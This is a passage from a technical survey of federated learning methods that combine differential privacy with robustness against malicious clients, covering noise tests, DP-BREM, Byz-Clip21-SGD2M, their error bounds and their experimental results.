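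The privacy budget for a whole training run is also probably much larger than the reported $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, because the paper sets the noise with the textbook formula for a single release and does not add up the privacy loss over repeated rounds. The noise is therefore probably much lighter than an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for the whole run would require. Nokia, which employs three of the paper's authors, has patented the algorithms.

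The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested the defence on different tasks. A server with trustworthy test data can detect a drop in accuracy, and noise interferes with that only moderately. Noise interferes more with identifying the client responsible, which requires comparing noisy updates. The accuracy test also misses backdoors, because they barely change performance on ordinary inputs. The 2025 paper did not test backdoors, attackers who cooperate, or clients with differing data, and it lists backdoors and differing data as future work.

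### Testing updates against the noise

A server that knows how much noise honest clients add can test whether each update contains that amount, as Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*. In the example with a million parameters and noise of 0.01 on each, the length of the noise varies by only about 0.007. An honest update, whose signal has a length of at most 1, therefore almost always has a length between 9.98 and 10.07. A false update sent without noise has a length of about 1 and fails the test. One whose signal is enlarged tenfold before the noise is added has a length of about 14 and also fails. The server can also check whether the individual values follow the expected bell curve.

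A malicious client can pass these checks by reversing its update, keeping it short and adding the proper noise. To catch it, the server can estimate the right direction by computing a gradient on a small dataset of its own, then score each update by its component in that direction. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the server's estimate is accurate, an honest update of length 1 scores about +1 and a reversed one about −1, a gap of 200 standard deviations. By contrast, the distance between those two updates is nearly the same as the distance between two honest ones. With client-level noise of 1 per parameter, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1, and the server would misjudge the sign for about 16% of clients in a single round. Combining scores from many rounds would reduce that error.

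Xiang and colleagues report good accuracy even with 90% of the clients malicious, which no rule that relies on an honest majority could achieve. Their result depends instead on the server's own data. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) object that this data has no privacy protection, and that the theory behind the method covers only one type of attack and loss functions that curve upward everywhere. Such data may also be unavailable. A group of hospitals, for example, may have no shared patient records that it can give to a server.

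### Averaging each client's updates over time

Another approach uses the clients' past behaviour. Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, had each client send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, in place of the latest gradient. In round $t$, client $i$ computes

$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{t,i} + \beta\,m_{t-1,i}$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is its new gradient and $\beta$ is a number below 1 that sets how much history to keep. Random variation in honest gradients partly cancels over time, while a malicious push in a constant direction does not. Suppose honest gradients vary with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker shifts its own by 1.5, small enough to pass as ordinary variation in any one round. With $\beta = 0.9$, the variation among the honest averages falls to about 0.23, and the attacker's shift is now 6.5 standard deviations.

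The server then caps the distance between each client's average and the previous overall average at $C$, and averages the results. With 100 clients, one attacker can move the outcome by at most $C/100$ per round. The server adds privacy noise only after this step, so the defence works on noise-free updates.

Gu and colleagues chose an average over a median because the median needs more noise. In their example, the values are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and one value can change by at most 1. That can change the average by 0.2 and the median by 1. With more values, each one affects the average less, but the median can still change by 1. One record also affects a client's momentum for many rounds, so they had to work out the privacy loss for momentum instead of using the standard calculation for gradients.

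*DP-BREM*, by Gu and colleagues, builds on a non-private method whose error bound shrinks as training continues, but with $f$ attackers the bound is $\sqrt{1+f}$ times as large as with none, or 3.3 times for ten attackers. Gu and colleagues calculate that privacy noise adds little to this bound. Islamov and colleagues argue that the calculation contradicts a known lower bound because it treats the clients' momentum values as independent draws from one distribution. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, *DP-BREM* was more accurate than earlier methods at the same sample-level privacy budget and withstood recent attacks better.

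The basic version requires clients to trust the server with their updates. A second version, DP-BREM+, removes that requirement. Clients generate the noise jointly, and a cryptographic protocol lets the server check that each update is within the size limit without seeing the update. Ordinary secure aggregation has no such check, so a malicious client could submit an update of any size without being detected. DP-BREM+ still assumes that most clients are honest.

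*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same ordering to client-level privacy. The clients and the server both keep momentum, and the server combines the results with a robust rule before adding the noise.

### Smoothing noisy updates on the server

Islamov and colleagues have clients add the noise, so that nobody has to trust the server. They warn that robust rules can amplify privacy noise and miss attackers hidden in it. Their algorithm, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, therefore reduces the noise before applying the robust rule to the updates.

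Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and an estimate of what it has already reported. In every round, it clips the difference between the two, adds noise and sends the result. The server keeps a copy of each client's estimate and adds only a small fraction of each new message, such as 1%. It then applies a robust rule to these copies instead of the messages. Over 100 rounds, a signal that always points the same way and has length $C$ adds up to 100 × 0.01 × $C$ = $C$ in the server's copy. Independent noise adds up to only $\sqrt{100}$ × 0.01 = 0.1 times the noise in one message. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about ten times higher in the copies than in a single message, but the copies react slowly to changes.

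Sending differences also corrects for clipping. If clipping cuts off part of a change, the remainder stays in the difference and the client sends it in later rounds. Islamov and colleagues could therefore prove that training converges without assuming that gradients have a maximum length, an assumption that Allouah and colleagues needed for their work on the privacy-robustness-utility trilemma. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and when it is small, the quantity that controls their error bound is

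$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt G\,\varepsilon} + \sqrt{c\,\gamma}\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{c\,\gamma}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $G$ the number of honest clients, $\gamma$ the share of malicious ones and $c$ a constant that depends on the robust rule. As in the trilemma, the middle term arises only when a system demands both privacy and robustness. Dividing it by the first, the cost of privacy alone, gives $\sqrt{c\gamma G}$. With 90 honest clients, 10 malicious ones and $c = 1$, the middle term is three times the first. The smoothing makes noisy updates easier to screen but does not remove the conflict between privacy and robustness.

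The experimental gains are uneven. On MNIST, with 20 honest clients and privacy budgets from $\varepsilon = 3$ to 23, the algorithm matched or beat both Allouah and colleagues' method and DP-SGD with a robust rule in place of the average when malicious clients sent the honest average multiplied by −10. When the attackers flipped labels, every method got worse as the number of attackers grew, but the new algorithm usually kept the highest accuracy, often by a wide margin.

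A variant that benefits from random sampling of records let Islamov and colleagues test at $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 3. On MNIST with 25 clients, ten of them malicious, and a simple fully connected network, it clearly outperformed both alternatives at $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 and above but did worse than both at 0.1. With a convolutional network, the differences were small. On CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference between the methods. The variant has no convergence proof. They also tried many combinations of step size and clipping bound for each method, and the reported $\varepsilon$ does not include the privacy loss from those trials.

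These defences differ in whom they require a client to trust and in what stops the attackers.

| Defence | Who adds the noise | What a client must trust for its privacy | What protection from attackers depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-level privacy alone, as certified by Xie and colleagues | Server | The server | A small ε, few attackers, and a server that clips and adds noise as promised |
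| Noise tests by Xiang and colleagues | Each client | Nobody else | Clean data held by the server |
| DP-BREM | Server | The server | An honest majority |
| DP-BREM+ | Clients jointly | The cryptographic protocol and an honest majority | An honest majority |
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | Each client | Nobody else | An honest majority |
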